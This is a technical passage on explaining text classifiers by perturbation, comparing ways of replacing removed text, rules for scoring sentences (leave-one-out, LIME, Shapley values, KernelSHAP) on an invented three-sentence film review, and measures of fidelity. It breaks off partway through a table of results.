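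BERT gives "a" a likelihood of 0.009 and "not" a likelihood of 0.002 as replacements for the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun." The probability of "positive" is 0.977 with "a" and 0.457 with "not". Inserting "not" changes the output a great deal, but it hardly affects the average because it is so unlikely.

The full sum would need more than 30,000 queries per token. Kim and colleagues therefore skip candidates with a likelihood below $10^{-5}$, and *Double Trouble* reached the same conclusions with only the ten most likely candidates. Even ten candidates require ten queries per token, compared with one for deletion.

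Kim and colleagues found that marginalisation gave neutral words in film reviews an average score of 0.053, compared with 0.175 when the padding token replaced the words. They also replaced the highest-scoring words of 700 sentences step by step, and the classifier's confidence fell fastest when marginalisation ranked the words. *Double Trouble* disputes the second result because the test used BERT to choose the replacements, which favoured marginalisation, since it also uses BERT. When the test deleted the words instead, marginalisation came last of four methods and deletion came first. Four other tests gave no evidence that marginalisation was better than deletion.

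The method also has a flaw that better data can't remove. Any highly predictable word will score near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. For example, BERT predicts the word "hot" in "hot air balloons" with a probability of 0.9997, so the average consists almost entirely of the classifier's output for the original text and barely differs from it. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero even when *Double Trouble* gave the classifier's final layer random weights. The flaw affects many words, because BERT guessed the missing word correctly between 49 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset.

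Kim and colleagues extend the formula to several tokens by filling the gaps one after another, but the number of combinations grows too fast for sentences. With ten candidates per position, a 27-word sentence has $10^{27}$ possible replacements, so a program can only try a small sample. *Double Trouble* suggests that marginalisation may be more useful for phrases than for single words. Whole sentences are rarely predictable word for word, but their content can be. If a review contains two complaints and one is removed, a likely replacement is another complaint, which makes the removed one seem unimportant.

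### Filling the gaps with BERT

A faster alternative is to fill each gap with only BERT's top prediction. *Double Trouble* added this to LIME, whose perturbations have so many gaps that a full average would be too slow. The new version did slightly but consistently better than ordinary LIME in tests that delete or replace the highest-scoring words in the training data, retrain the classifier and measure the loss of accuracy, but it agreed slightly less well with the words that people highlighted. More natural perturbations therefore helped when many words were missing, although *Double Trouble* found no benefit from replacing single words.

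Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, are more sceptical. They discuss Anchors, which looks for a small set of words that is enough to keep a prediction the same. When BERT filled the gaps instead of a placeholder, Anchors became about ten times slower, even on short documents, and the explanations were not significantly better. Many of the filled sentences were still meaningless, probably because there were so many gaps. *A Sea of Words* (2022) proves that Anchors' sampling amounts to giving each word outside the chosen set a one-in-two chance of being replaced, so BERT has to predict about half the text from the rest.

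FRED, a method by Lopardo and colleagues, can replace a word with a random one that has the same part of speech and the opposite sentiment. In "poor drinks, decent food, great service", "great" might become "slow". They reason that replacing "great" with "amazing" would change the model's output little and so hide the word's influence. But "slow" adds a criticism that the reviewer never made, so the score compares praise with criticism rather than with the absence of praise. FRED also has a version that uses placeholders, and neither version was better in all of their tests.

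### Rewriting with a language model

Large language models can write more fluent replacements than BERT, and can follow instructions about what to change. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use one to produce the perturbed texts for LIME. The black-box model is still the classifier, and the language model only prepares its inputs. The method has five steps:

1. It draws 20 different patterns of words to keep and words to replace.
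2. For ten patterns, the language model fills the gaps with words that suit the context and should preserve the classifier's label. Mihaila and colleagues call this neutral infill.
3. For the other ten, it chooses words that should push the classifier towards a different label, which they call boundary infill. The prompt forbids synonyms for important words, so that "terrible" becomes "great" and not "poor".
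4. The classifier labels all 20 texts.
5. The method fits a linear surrogate as LIME does, but measures closeness to the original by meaning as well as wording.

Each pattern produces exactly one text, and the words to keep must stay unchanged. These constraints are meant to solve a problem with LLiMe, an earlier method in which a language model paraphrases the text freely. A paraphrase can change word choice, syntax and tone together, so the surrogate can't separate their effects on the output.

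Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 short texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model. They used ROC-AUC to compare the scores with the words people marked as reasons for the label. ROC-AUC is the chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give about 0.5.

| Method | How it tests the text | Film reviews | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
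|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Deletes tokens | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | Deletes tokens | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | Uses the model's internals | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | Paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | Fills chosen gaps | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that their method, LIME-LLM, improves on LIME by 34 to 135 per cent, and they attribute LIME's poor results to the broken texts it creates by deleting tokens. But broken texts can't be the whole explanation, because SHAP also deletes tokens and scores much better than LIME on two of the three tasks. On ungrammatical sentences, LIME-LLM is only 0.054 ahead of SHAP. LIME's 0.255 is also far below the 0.5 or so that pure noise would give, so something must have pushed the marked words systematically towards the bottom of the ranking.

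These results concern plausibility more than fidelity, since the standard is human judgement rather than the classifier's behaviour. The method also tends to replace words that are likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words, which could bring the scores closer to human opinion even if the classifier relied on something else. One way to check would be to give the classifier random weights, as *Double Trouble* did.

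The choice of language model affects the result, which fell from 0.681 to 0.578 for film reviews when GPT-4.1 replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5. Boundary infill also depends on the language model's ability to change the label. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods of finding small edits that reverse a BERT classifier's output. The methods based on language models produced the most natural text but often failed to reverse the output. Such a failure wouldn't corrupt LIME-LLM's surrogate, which uses the classifier's actual output, but the text would provide less information about which words can change the label.

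LIME-LLM needed one call to the language model per explanation, averaging 844 input tokens and 1,806 output tokens, and took about 23 seconds in total. LLiMe made 3,550 calls for the same 150 texts and took eleven hours. It also produced no valid explanation for 86 per cent of the hate-speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases. Mihaila and colleagues haven't tested their method on long documents or on models that generate text, so its value for sentence-level explanations is unknown.

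### What the replacement adds

Deletion is the only method that adds no words to the text, but even deletion brings together two sentences that were not adjacent before. What each method could introduce can be illustrated with the warning in the hotel review, "A friend warned us that it was dirty and loud." The replacement sentences are invented.

| Method | What takes the warning's place | What this adds | Cost per altered text |
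|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | A link between "None of that was true" and the website's promise | One query |
| Placeholder | A symbol | A sign that something is missing, and any response the model has to the symbol | One query |
| BERT infill | "A friend told us that it was small and old." | BERT's guess about what such reviews contain | One query, plus runs of BERT |
| Marginalisation | Many such sentences in turn | An average over BERT's guesses | One query per candidate, plus runs of BERT |
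| Neutral rewriting | "A friend warned us that it was overpriced." | A different complaint, which the next sentence also rejects | One query, plus text from a language model |
| Boundary rewriting | "A friend told us that it had a lovely garden." | Praise, which the next sentence turns into a complaint | One query, plus text from a language model |

Neutral rewriting would leave the review positive and give the warning a score near zero, whereas deletion gave it +0.75. Both scores can be correct, because deletion tests whether the label depends on having any sentence in that place, while neutral rewriting tests whether it depends on this particular complaint.

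A program could instead delete the warning and repair the sentence after it. "None of that was true" would become "The hotel was neither dirty nor loud", which makes sense on its own. But this puts the deleted information back into the text, so the repaired review can't show how the classifier behaves without it. There is also rarely a single correct repair. *Decontextualization* (2021), on rewriting sentences so that they make sense alone, found that annotators disagreed about what information to add, and sometimes about whether a rewrite was possible.

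Scores from different replacement methods are therefore not directly comparable. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluates explanations of six models, warns that results depend on how tokens are removed and recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations. With a few extra queries, a user can score a text once with deletion and once with a placeholder. If a sentence's score changes sharply between the two, as it might for the friend's warning, its influence probably comes from the sentences around it or from the model's response to the placeholder.

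## Computing a score for each sentence

Once a program has recorded the model's output for each altered text, it has to turn those outputs into one score per sentence. Different rules can produce different scores from the same outputs. This short review will serve as the example for all of them:

- **A.** "The plot makes no sense."
- **B.** "The acting is wooden."
- **C.** "The music is lovely."

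Three sentences allow eight texts, from the empty one to the full review. Suppose that a classifier responds to them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Sentences kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "negative" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two complaints are redundant. Either one raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and adding the other changes nothing. In the formulas below, $N$ is the set of all sentences, $M$ is their number, and $v(S)$ is the probability when the text contains only the sentences in $S$, so $v(\{A,C\}) = 0.8$.

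In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) describe 26 explanation methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to observe, and how to summarise the results. The scoring rule is the third choice. They note that a model's response to every possible subset is generally too complex to communicate, so a summary has to leave something out, as it does here in reducing eight probabilities to three scores.

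### Leave-one-out

The simplest rule removes each sentence once and records how far the probability falls:

$$\phi_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For the plot complaint this gives $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. The acting complaint also scores 0, and the praise scores $0.8 - 0.9 = -0.1$. The method needs $M+1$ queries, four in this case.

All three scores correctly measure how much the probability changes when one sentence is deleted. Deleting the plot complaint alone would leave the probability at 0.8. But a reader who sees two zeros may conclude that the classifier ignores both complaints, and the explanation then contains no reason for the label. Deleting both complaints would lower the probability to 0.3 and turn the label positive, but leave-one-out never runs the classifier on that text.

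Covert and colleagues connect removal with the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except for one factor. The comparison can also start from the empty text, adding one sentence at a time:

$$\phi_i = v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$$

Now each complaint scores +0.4 and the praise −0.2. These scores add up to 0.6, although the full review is only 0.3 above the empty text, because each complaint gets full credit for an effect that they share. Both rules require only one altered text per sentence, whereas rules that consider every combination of sentences can require all $2^M$ texts.

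### GUTEK

Rychener and colleagues compute their scores with a regression. GUTEK splits the text into sentences, creates altered texts by removing as few sentences as possible, and fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs:

$$\min_{\beta_0, \dots, \beta_M} \; \sum_{S \in \mathcal{D}} \Bigl( v(S) - \beta_0 - \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \Bigr)^2$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of texts that the program has queried, and the coefficient $\beta_i$ is the score of sentence $i$. The program first removes each sentence on its own, then two sentences at a time, and so on until it runs out of queries. Rychener and colleagues think that an explanation should rest mainly on small changes to the text. LIME does this by giving less weight in the regression to texts far from the original, but Rychener and colleagues consider weights unnecessary when the collection contains only texts close to the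 original.

The regression has four coefficients to fit four outputs, those for the full review and the three single removals, so it fits them perfectly. This gives $\beta_0 = 0.9$ and scores of 0, 0 and −0.1, the same as leave-one-out. The perfect fit is little evidence that the surrogate is accurate on the other texts. For the praise alone, the surrogate predicts $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, but the classifier gives 0.3.

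GUTEK differs from leave-one-out only when it also removes sentences in combination. If it adds all three removals of two sentences, each complaint scores +0.188 and the praise −0.163. If it has only one more query, the result depends on which pair it removes:

| Fifth text | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A remains | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Only B remains | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
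| Only C remains | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.025 |

The first two texts contain a complaint and fit the existing surrogate, so the scores stay the same. The third text shows the redundancy but also gives the praise a slightly positive score, as if the praise had made the review more negative.

Longer texts can have the same problem. Rychener and colleagues tested GUTEK with ten queries on passages that average about five sentences. For a five-sentence passage, ten queries cover every single-sentence removal but only about half of the ten possible pairs. A program can avoid favouring some pairs over others by running all removals of a given size before fitting the regression.

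### LIME with sentences as units

LIME also fits a linear surrogate, and it can explain sentences if the user chooses them as its units. It differs from GUTEK in how it selects and weights the texts. In the procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, LIME first draws at random how many units to keep, with every number equally likely, and then draws which ones. For a ten-sentence review, it therefore draws about as many texts with two sentences as with nine, whereas GUTEK starts with all the texts that have nine. LIME keeps the explanation local by using the distance weights described earlier, whose width $\sigma$ sets how quickly they fall.

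The choice of $\sigma$ strongly affects the scores in the example. Suppose the program measures cosine distance on the rows of ones and zeros and uses each of the seven non-empty texts once, without limiting the number of sentences. With $\sigma = 0.25$, a text missing one sentence has a weight of 0.58, and a text missing two has a weight of 0.06.

| Width $\sigma$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
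|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | +0.054 | +0.054 | −0.091 |
| 0.5 | +0.151 | +0.151 | −0.128 |
| Very large | +0.188 | +0.188 | −0.163 |

A narrow width gives the same scores as leave-one-out, and a wide one gives the same scores as GUTEK with all removals of one or two sentences. The classifier and its outputs are the same in every row. A user who doesn't know the width can't tell whether a score of +0.05 means that the sentence matters little or that the program gave little weight to the texts in which it matters.

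Limiting $K$, the number of units in the explanation, can also hide a redundant sentence. If $K = 1$ and LIME weights all eight texts equally, A and B tie for first place. The explanation then includes only one of the two complaints, although the classifier treats them alike.

Separately, Madsen and colleagues warn that the weights of a linear model can be misleading when its input features are correlated. In sentence-level LIME, this would happen if the random draws nearly always kept or removed A and B together. The regression could then estimate their joint effect but not divide it between them. More varied draws would fix this, but they wouldn't remove the redundancy in the example, which comes from how the classifier responds to the complaints.

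### Shapley values

Leave-one-out measures a sentence's effect when all the others are present. The Shapley value averages its effect over every order in which the sentences could be added to an empty text. A three-sentence review has six orders:

| Order | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| A, C, B | +0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
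| B, C, A | 0 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| C, A, B | +0.5 | 0 | −0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| **Average** | **+0.217** | **+0.217** | **−0.133** |

Whichever complaint comes first gets the credit, and each comes first in half of the orders. The averages add up to 0.3, the difference between the model's output on the full review and its output on the empty text.

Listing every order soon becomes impractical, since ten sentences have 3,628,800 of them. But many orders lead to the same comparison, so the average can run over sets instead:

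$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$|S|$ is the number of sentences in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the sentences in $S$ come before sentence $i$ in a random order. With three sentences, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other sentences, and 1/6 when it contains one of them. The score of A is therefore

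$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.9-0.9) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.8-0.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.8-0.8) = 0.217.$$

The main argument for Shapley values is a uniqueness theorem. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out the four conditions that only this formula satisfies. For sentences, they mean the following:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the difference between the full and the empty text.
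- **Symmetry.** Two sentences with the same effect in every context get the same score.
- **Null player.** A sentence that never changes the output scores zero.
- **Linearity.** If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, a sentence's score is the sum of its scores for those models.

Leave-one-out fails the efficiency condition in the example because its scores add up to −0.1 instead of 0.3. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of conditions, including consistency. Consistency requires that if a sentence has at least as large an effect in a second model as in the first, whatever other sentences are present, its score in the second model is not lower.

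The theorem takes the eight probabilities as given, so it does not rule out misleading ones, such as a classifier's output for a placeholder or for a sentence that has lost its context. According to Sarpong and Commey, how to define an absent feature is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation.

The empty text requires particular caution because few classifiers have learned to handle a review with no words. Suppose the classifier gave the empty text a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5 and responded to every other text as before. Each complaint's Shapley value would fall from 0.217 to 0.15, and the praise's value would fall from −0.133 to −0.2. The leave-one-out scores would not change, since that method doesn't use the empty text. A Shapley explanation of a real review can therefore change because of the model's response to an input that no reviewer would submit.

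### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values from a weighted regression. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression yields them if it has no complexity penalty and replaces LIME's distance weights with

$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}.$$

Here $\binom{M}{|S|}$ is the number of texts with as many sentences as $S$. The weight is largest for texts that are nearly full or nearly empty. For a ten-sentence review, a text with one or nine sentences has a weight of 0.1, while a text with five has a weight of about 0.0014. LIME's weights keep falling as more sentences are removed, but these weights rise again as the text nears empty. A text with one sentence shows what that sentence does on its own, and a text with nine shows what the missing sentence adds to the rest.

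For the empty text and the full text, the denominator is zero, which makes the weight infinite, so the surrogate must match the classifier exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee build these two conditions into the equations before solving them. Software can instead use a very large weight, such as the one million that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions.

In a three-sentence review, the other six texts all have a weight of 1/3, so KernelSHAP differs from an unweighted regression on all eight texts only in matching the two ends exactly. The unweighted regression gives scores of 0.225, 0.225 and −0.125, which add up to 0.325 instead of 0.3. These scores are called Banzhaf values, and each is the plain average of a sentence's effects in all contexts.

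The two surrogates make different errors:

| Sentences kept | Classifier | Unweighted surrogate | KernelSHAP surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.5 |
| A (or B) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.717 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.367 |
| A, B | 0.9 | 1.025 | 0.933 |
| A, C (or B, C) | 0.8 | 0.675 | 0.583 |
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The unweighted surrogate predicts an impossible probability of 1.025 for the two complaints together. KernelSHAP matches the full review but is further off when one complaint is missing. Its total squared error over the eight texts is 0.167, compared with 0.105 for the unweighted surrogate. So scores that add up correctly don't guarantee a closer match to the classifier on altered texts.

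*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) observes that different weightings of the same regression produce different known sets of scores, so the weights can determine what a score means. The weights matter most when sentences interact, because an additive model would have the same scores under any of these weightings. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the Shapley weights with LIME's exponential weights and found that the two divided non-linear effects among features quite differently.

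For longer texts, KernelSHAP queries the model on a sample of the possible texts instead of all of them. The R and Python package described in *shapr* (2025) draws them with probabilities proportional to their weights and always includes the empty and the full text. KernelSHAP estimates all the scores from one set of queries, while the older sampling method that Lundberg and Lee describe estimates each feature's score separately. They report that KernelSHAP needs fewer queries for similar accuracy. The scores are still estimates and can change from run to run. As *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) notes, the proof that the regression returns Shapley values assumes that all subsets are available.

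### Why the scores disagree

None of the methods has made an arithmetical error. They use different texts or weight them differently:

| Method | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| GUTEK, single removals | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| GUTEK, removals of one or two | +0.188 | +0.188 | −0.163 | +0.213 |
| LIME's weights, $\sigma = 0.25$ | +0.054 | +0.054 | −0.091 | +0.018 |
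| Unweighted regression, all eight texts | +0.225 | +0.225 | −0.125 | +0.325 |
| Shapley values | +0.217 | +0.217 | −0.133 | +0.3 |

The scores of A and B vary so much because the effect of each depends on which other sentences are present. Adding A raises the probability by 0.4 or 0.5 if B is absent, but doesn't change it if B is present. Leave-one-out and GUTEK's single removals measure only the second case, and the other methods mix the two in different proportions. Scores for C vary less because its effect is always between −0.1 and −0.2.

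Averaging gives both complaints some credit but doesn't reveal that they are redundant. Sarpong and Commey use the model $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$, whose output is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. Measured against an empty input, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/2. The values are the same for a model whose output is 1 if at least one feature is present, so the two scores can't distinguish a model that needs both features from one that needs only one.

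Comparing the effect of adding a sentence to the empty input with the effect of removing it from the full input does distinguish the two models. In the model that needs both features, each feature has an effect of 0 when added to the empty input and 1 when removed from the full input. In the model that needs only one, these values are reversed. The complaints in the film review follow the second pattern, with an effect of +0.4 when added to the empty text and 0 when removed from the full text. For $M$ sentences, this check takes at most $2M+2$ queries. It can show that a sentence's effect depends on other sentences, but in a longer text it won't identify which ones.

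To identify them, a program can measure the interaction of a pair directly:

$$\Delta_{AB}(S) = v(S \cup \{A,B\}) - v(S \cup \{A\}) - v(S \cup \{B\}) + v(S)$$

If the two effects add up, the result is zero. A negative value means that A and B together have less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a positive value means that they have more. The result is $0.9 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0.5 = -0.4$ without the praise and $0.8 - 0.8 - 0.8 + 0.3 = -0.5$ with it. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey discuss, averages such differences and gives scores to groups of features as well as to single ones. Scoring pairs makes the explanation longer, since ten sentences already form 45 pairs. Long inputs also need special methods to find the important interactions without testing every pair.

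Some interaction can result from the scale of the output. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so two complaints that each add 0.4 to a starting value of 0.5 can't both have their full effect. Covert and colleagues note that explanation methods may instead use log-odds, which have no upper limit. Each complaint alone multiplies the odds of "negative" by nine, from 1:1 to 9:1. If their effects added up on the log-odds scale, together they would give odds of 81:1, or a probability of 0.988. The classifier gives 0.9, so the complaints are redundant on this scale too. The scale does affect the scores' relative sizes. In Shapley values, the praise is 62 per cent as strong as one complaint on the probability scale and 75 per cent as strong on the log-odds scale.

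### Direct and indirect scores

All the scores so far are direct, meaning that the program computes them by removing whole sentences. Zafar and colleagues also compute indirect scores by scoring each token and adding up the token scores in each sentence. Indirect scores require no further queries if a token-level explanation already exists. Indirect scoring also makes sentence scores possible for Integrated Gradients, which uses a model's internals and assigns scores to tokens. Zafar and colleagues only sum token scores from methods whose token scores add up to the model's output, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

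Summing keeps the total the same but can divide the credit differently. Suppose a review reads "The acting is wooden and stiff. The plot is senseless." Suppose also that any one of the words "wooden", "stiff" and "senseless" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.5 to 0.9, that adding the others doesn't raise it further, and that the remaining words have no effect.

| Sentence | Indirect Shapley score | Direct Shapley score |
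|---|---|---|
| "The acting is wooden and stiff." | 0.133 + 0.133 = 0.267 | 0.2 |
| "The plot is senseless." | 0.133 | 0.2 |

The indirect method divides the increase of 0.4 among three words, so the sentence with two of them gets two thirds of the credit. The direct method divides the increase equally between the two sentences. Removing either sentence has the same effect, so the direct method better reflects what happens when someone deletes a sentence. The indirect method describes the effect of removing single words, and it can require querying the classifier on many ungrammatical texts.

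Zafar and colleagues justify summing partly by the common assumption that features are independent, which is a strong assumption for words in a sentence. A classifier may respond to "not good" as a unit, but half of all possible token-level texts contain only one of the two words, and the token scores depend partly on these texts. In Zafar and colleagues' fidelity test, direct SHAP scores did better than indirect ones for every model and dataset.

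### Repeating the calculation

Sampling is another source of disagreement, because two runs of the same method on the same review can produce different scores. Zafar and colleagues measured this by running SHAP ten times on each input and listing the 25 per cent of units with the highest scores in each run. For every pair of runs, they divided the number of units in both lists by the number in at least one. For example, two lists of two sentences that share one sentence have an overlap of one third. They used the median over all pairs of runs as the overlap for that input.

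The experiments tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on three datasets, which makes twelve settings. The table shows the overlap for sentence scores minus the overlap for token scores, in percentage points. Each range covers the four trained models.

| | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sentences | 10 | 8 | 117 |
| Direct sentence scores | +62 to +67 | +25 to +65 | +12 to +36 |
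| Indirect sentence scores | −5 to 0 | −2 to +13 | −17 to +8 |

Direct sentence scores were more stable than token scores in all twelve settings, but indirect sentence scores were less stable than token scores in eight of them. Showing readers sentences instead of tokens is therefore not enough to make an explanation more stable. The improvement appears when the program also removes whole sentences, which leaves it with far fewer scores to estimate. This is consistent with Rychener and colleagues' suggestion that variability is lower because there are fewer possible texts.

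For short texts, the result was almost guaranteed, because each run used $2M + 2{,}048$ altered texts, more than the number of possible versions of any text with up to eleven sentences. A ten-sentence film review, for example, has 1,024 versions, and the run used 2,068 altered texts. The Wikipedia articles are a harder test, because the altered texts could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible versions of a text with 117 sentences. Direct scores still had the advantage there, but it was smaller.

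Zafar and colleagues repeated the test on models whose weights they had partly randomised. Direct sentence scores were again more stable than token scores in all twelve settings, by 19 to 66 points, so the advantage doesn't depend on the model having learned its task. A stable score can still be uninformative. For example, leave-one-out involves no sampling, so it would give the two complaints in the film review a score of zero every time.

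## Measuring fidelity to the model

The complaint about the plot in the three-sentence film review scored from 0 to +0.225, depending on the scoring method. A measure of fidelity should show which scores match the classifier's behaviour, but different measures favour different scores because they define a match differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found no standard definition behind the tests they surveyed, only a few assumptions that researchers often leave unstated. One is that each part of a text contributes independently of the others. The film review breaks this assumption because the complaints about the plot (A) and the acting (B) are redundant. The third sentence (C) praises the music.

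### Predicting the output on altered texts

A surrogate predicts the classifier's output for every combination of sentences, so the most direct test is to compare its predictions with the real outputs. The usual summary of this comparison is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \hat{v}(S)\bigr)^2}{\sum_S \bigl(v(S) - \bar{v}\bigr)^2}.$$

As before, $v(S)$ is the classifier's output for the sentences in $S$. The surrogate's prediction is $\hat{v}(S)$, and $\bar{v}$ is the average output over all the texts in the test. A perfect surrogate has an $R^2$ of 1. One that does only as well as always predicting the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

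The unweighted regression on all eight versions of the review has a total squared error of 0.105. The outputs' squared distances from their average add up to 0.339, so $R^2$ is 0.69. Least squares finds the additive surrogate with the smallest squared error, so no other can do better on these texts. The remaining 0.31 is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that one fixed number per sentence can't express.

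The result also depends on which texts the test includes. The leave-one-out surrogate fits the full review and the three single removals exactly, so its $R^2$ on those four texts is 1. It is also right about each complaint alone, but it is off by 0.4 on the empty text and by 0.5 on the praise alone. These errors lower its $R^2$ over all eight texts to −0.21. A test should therefore use held-out texts, which played no part in fitting the surrogate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested *ContextCite* this way, measuring the surrogate's error on new random removals.

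A related measure, explanation infidelity, uses only the scores and ignores the surrogate's constant term. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a general formula, which for sentences becomes

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{R}\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i \in R} \phi_i - \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus R)\bigr]\Bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

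$R$ is a randomly chosen set of sentences to remove. The scores of the sentences in $R$ should add up to the fall in the model's output when all of them are removed. A lower value is better because it means a smaller gap between the two.

*ContextCite* uses a third measure, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers first developed to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. *ContextCite* takes a random sample of altered texts and adds up the scores of the sentences that remain in each. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between these sums and the model's outputs. It is 1 if the sums rank the texts in the same order as the outputs do. Only the order matters, so doubling every score would not change the LDS.

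The table applies all three measures to the film review, counting each of the eight texts once.

| Scores | $R^2$ (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | LDS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −0.21 | 0.051 | 0.57 |
| LIME's weights, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.22 | 0.031 | **0.86** |
| Shapley values | 0.51 | **0.021** | 0.81 |
| Unweighted regression | **0.69** | 0.023 | 0.81 |

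A different method scores best on each measure. The unweighted regression has the best $R^2$ partly because it can choose its constant term freely. It loses this advantage under infidelity, which starts from the classifier's actual output on the full review. LIME has the best LDS because its scores rank the full review below a review with only one complaint, as the classifier does (0.8 against 0.9), while Shapley values reverse that order. But LIME's surrogate predicts 0.71 for the praise alone instead of 0.3. This error doesn't affect the LDS because the praise alone still ranks last.

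Sarpong and Commey describe a simpler check of whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the full text and the empty one. They note that some methods pass it trivially. Shapley values always pass it, however large their surrogate's errors on other texts.

### Deleting or keeping the top sentences

Other measures take the highest-scoring sentences, $R$, and observe what happens without them or with nothing else:

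$$\mathrm{Comprehensiveness}(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R), \qquad \mathrm{Sufficiency}(R) = v(N) - v(R).$$

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier's confidence depends on the sentences in the explanation. Low sufficiency is better because it means that confidence stays high when only those sentences remain. The names of these metrics vary. For example, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) also calls comprehensiveness "sensitivity".

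| Sentences in the explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.1 |
| A, B | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0 |

An explanation that names only the plot complaint scores very poorly on comprehensiveness and very well on sufficiency. The plot complaint is enough to produce the label, but removing it doesn't change the label, because the complaint about the acting would produce the same one. Sufficiency is even slightly negative, since the classifier is more confident given the plot complaint alone than given the full review.

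Comprehensiveness can also be negative, as it is for the praise. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) studies how removing parts of a language model affects its explanations. It treats a negative value as a sign that the scores may be unfaithful, because the model becomes more confident without the supposedly important text. That interpretation is right here, since an explanation that named the praise as the main reason for a negative label would be wrong.

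Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also rank the same explanations in opposite order. An explanation that names the whole review scores better on comprehensiveness than one that names only the plot complaint, but worse on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues show that this can happen with any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how many sentences $R$ contains, so researchers often average each measure over several sizes of $R$. This average is called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Removing the top sentence of the film review leaves the output unchanged, and removing the top two lowers it by 0.5, so the AOPC for these two sizes is 0.25.

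*ContextCite* measures comprehensiveness with log-probabilities and calls it the top-$k$ drop. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that no method can beat leave-one-out when $k = 1$, because it tries removing each sentence on its own and ranks the one whose removal does the most damage first. In the film review, even the most damaging single removal has no effect, so leave-one-out gets the best possible top-1 drop while giving both reasons for the label a score of zero.

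All the methods in the table above rank the two complaints joint first and the praise last. Deletion tests that use only the ranking, such as comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC, therefore give the same result for every method. But a reader would probably draw different conclusions from scores of 0, 0 and −0.1 than from scores of +0.217, +0.217 and −0.133.

Deletion tests can also suffer from the out-of-distribution problem, especially when they measure sufficiency in longer texts. Testing one sentence from a ten-sentence review means deleting the other nine, and the classifier may have been trained on few reviews that short.

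### Deleting text until the label changes

Zafar and colleagues removed units from the highest score down until the classifier changed its label, then recorded the percentage of the text's tokens they had removed. They call this percentage infidelity, although it isn't the squared error defined above. A lower value is again better. The table shows their averages for BERT with SHAP.

| Units | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia articles |
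|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15% | 25% | 38% |
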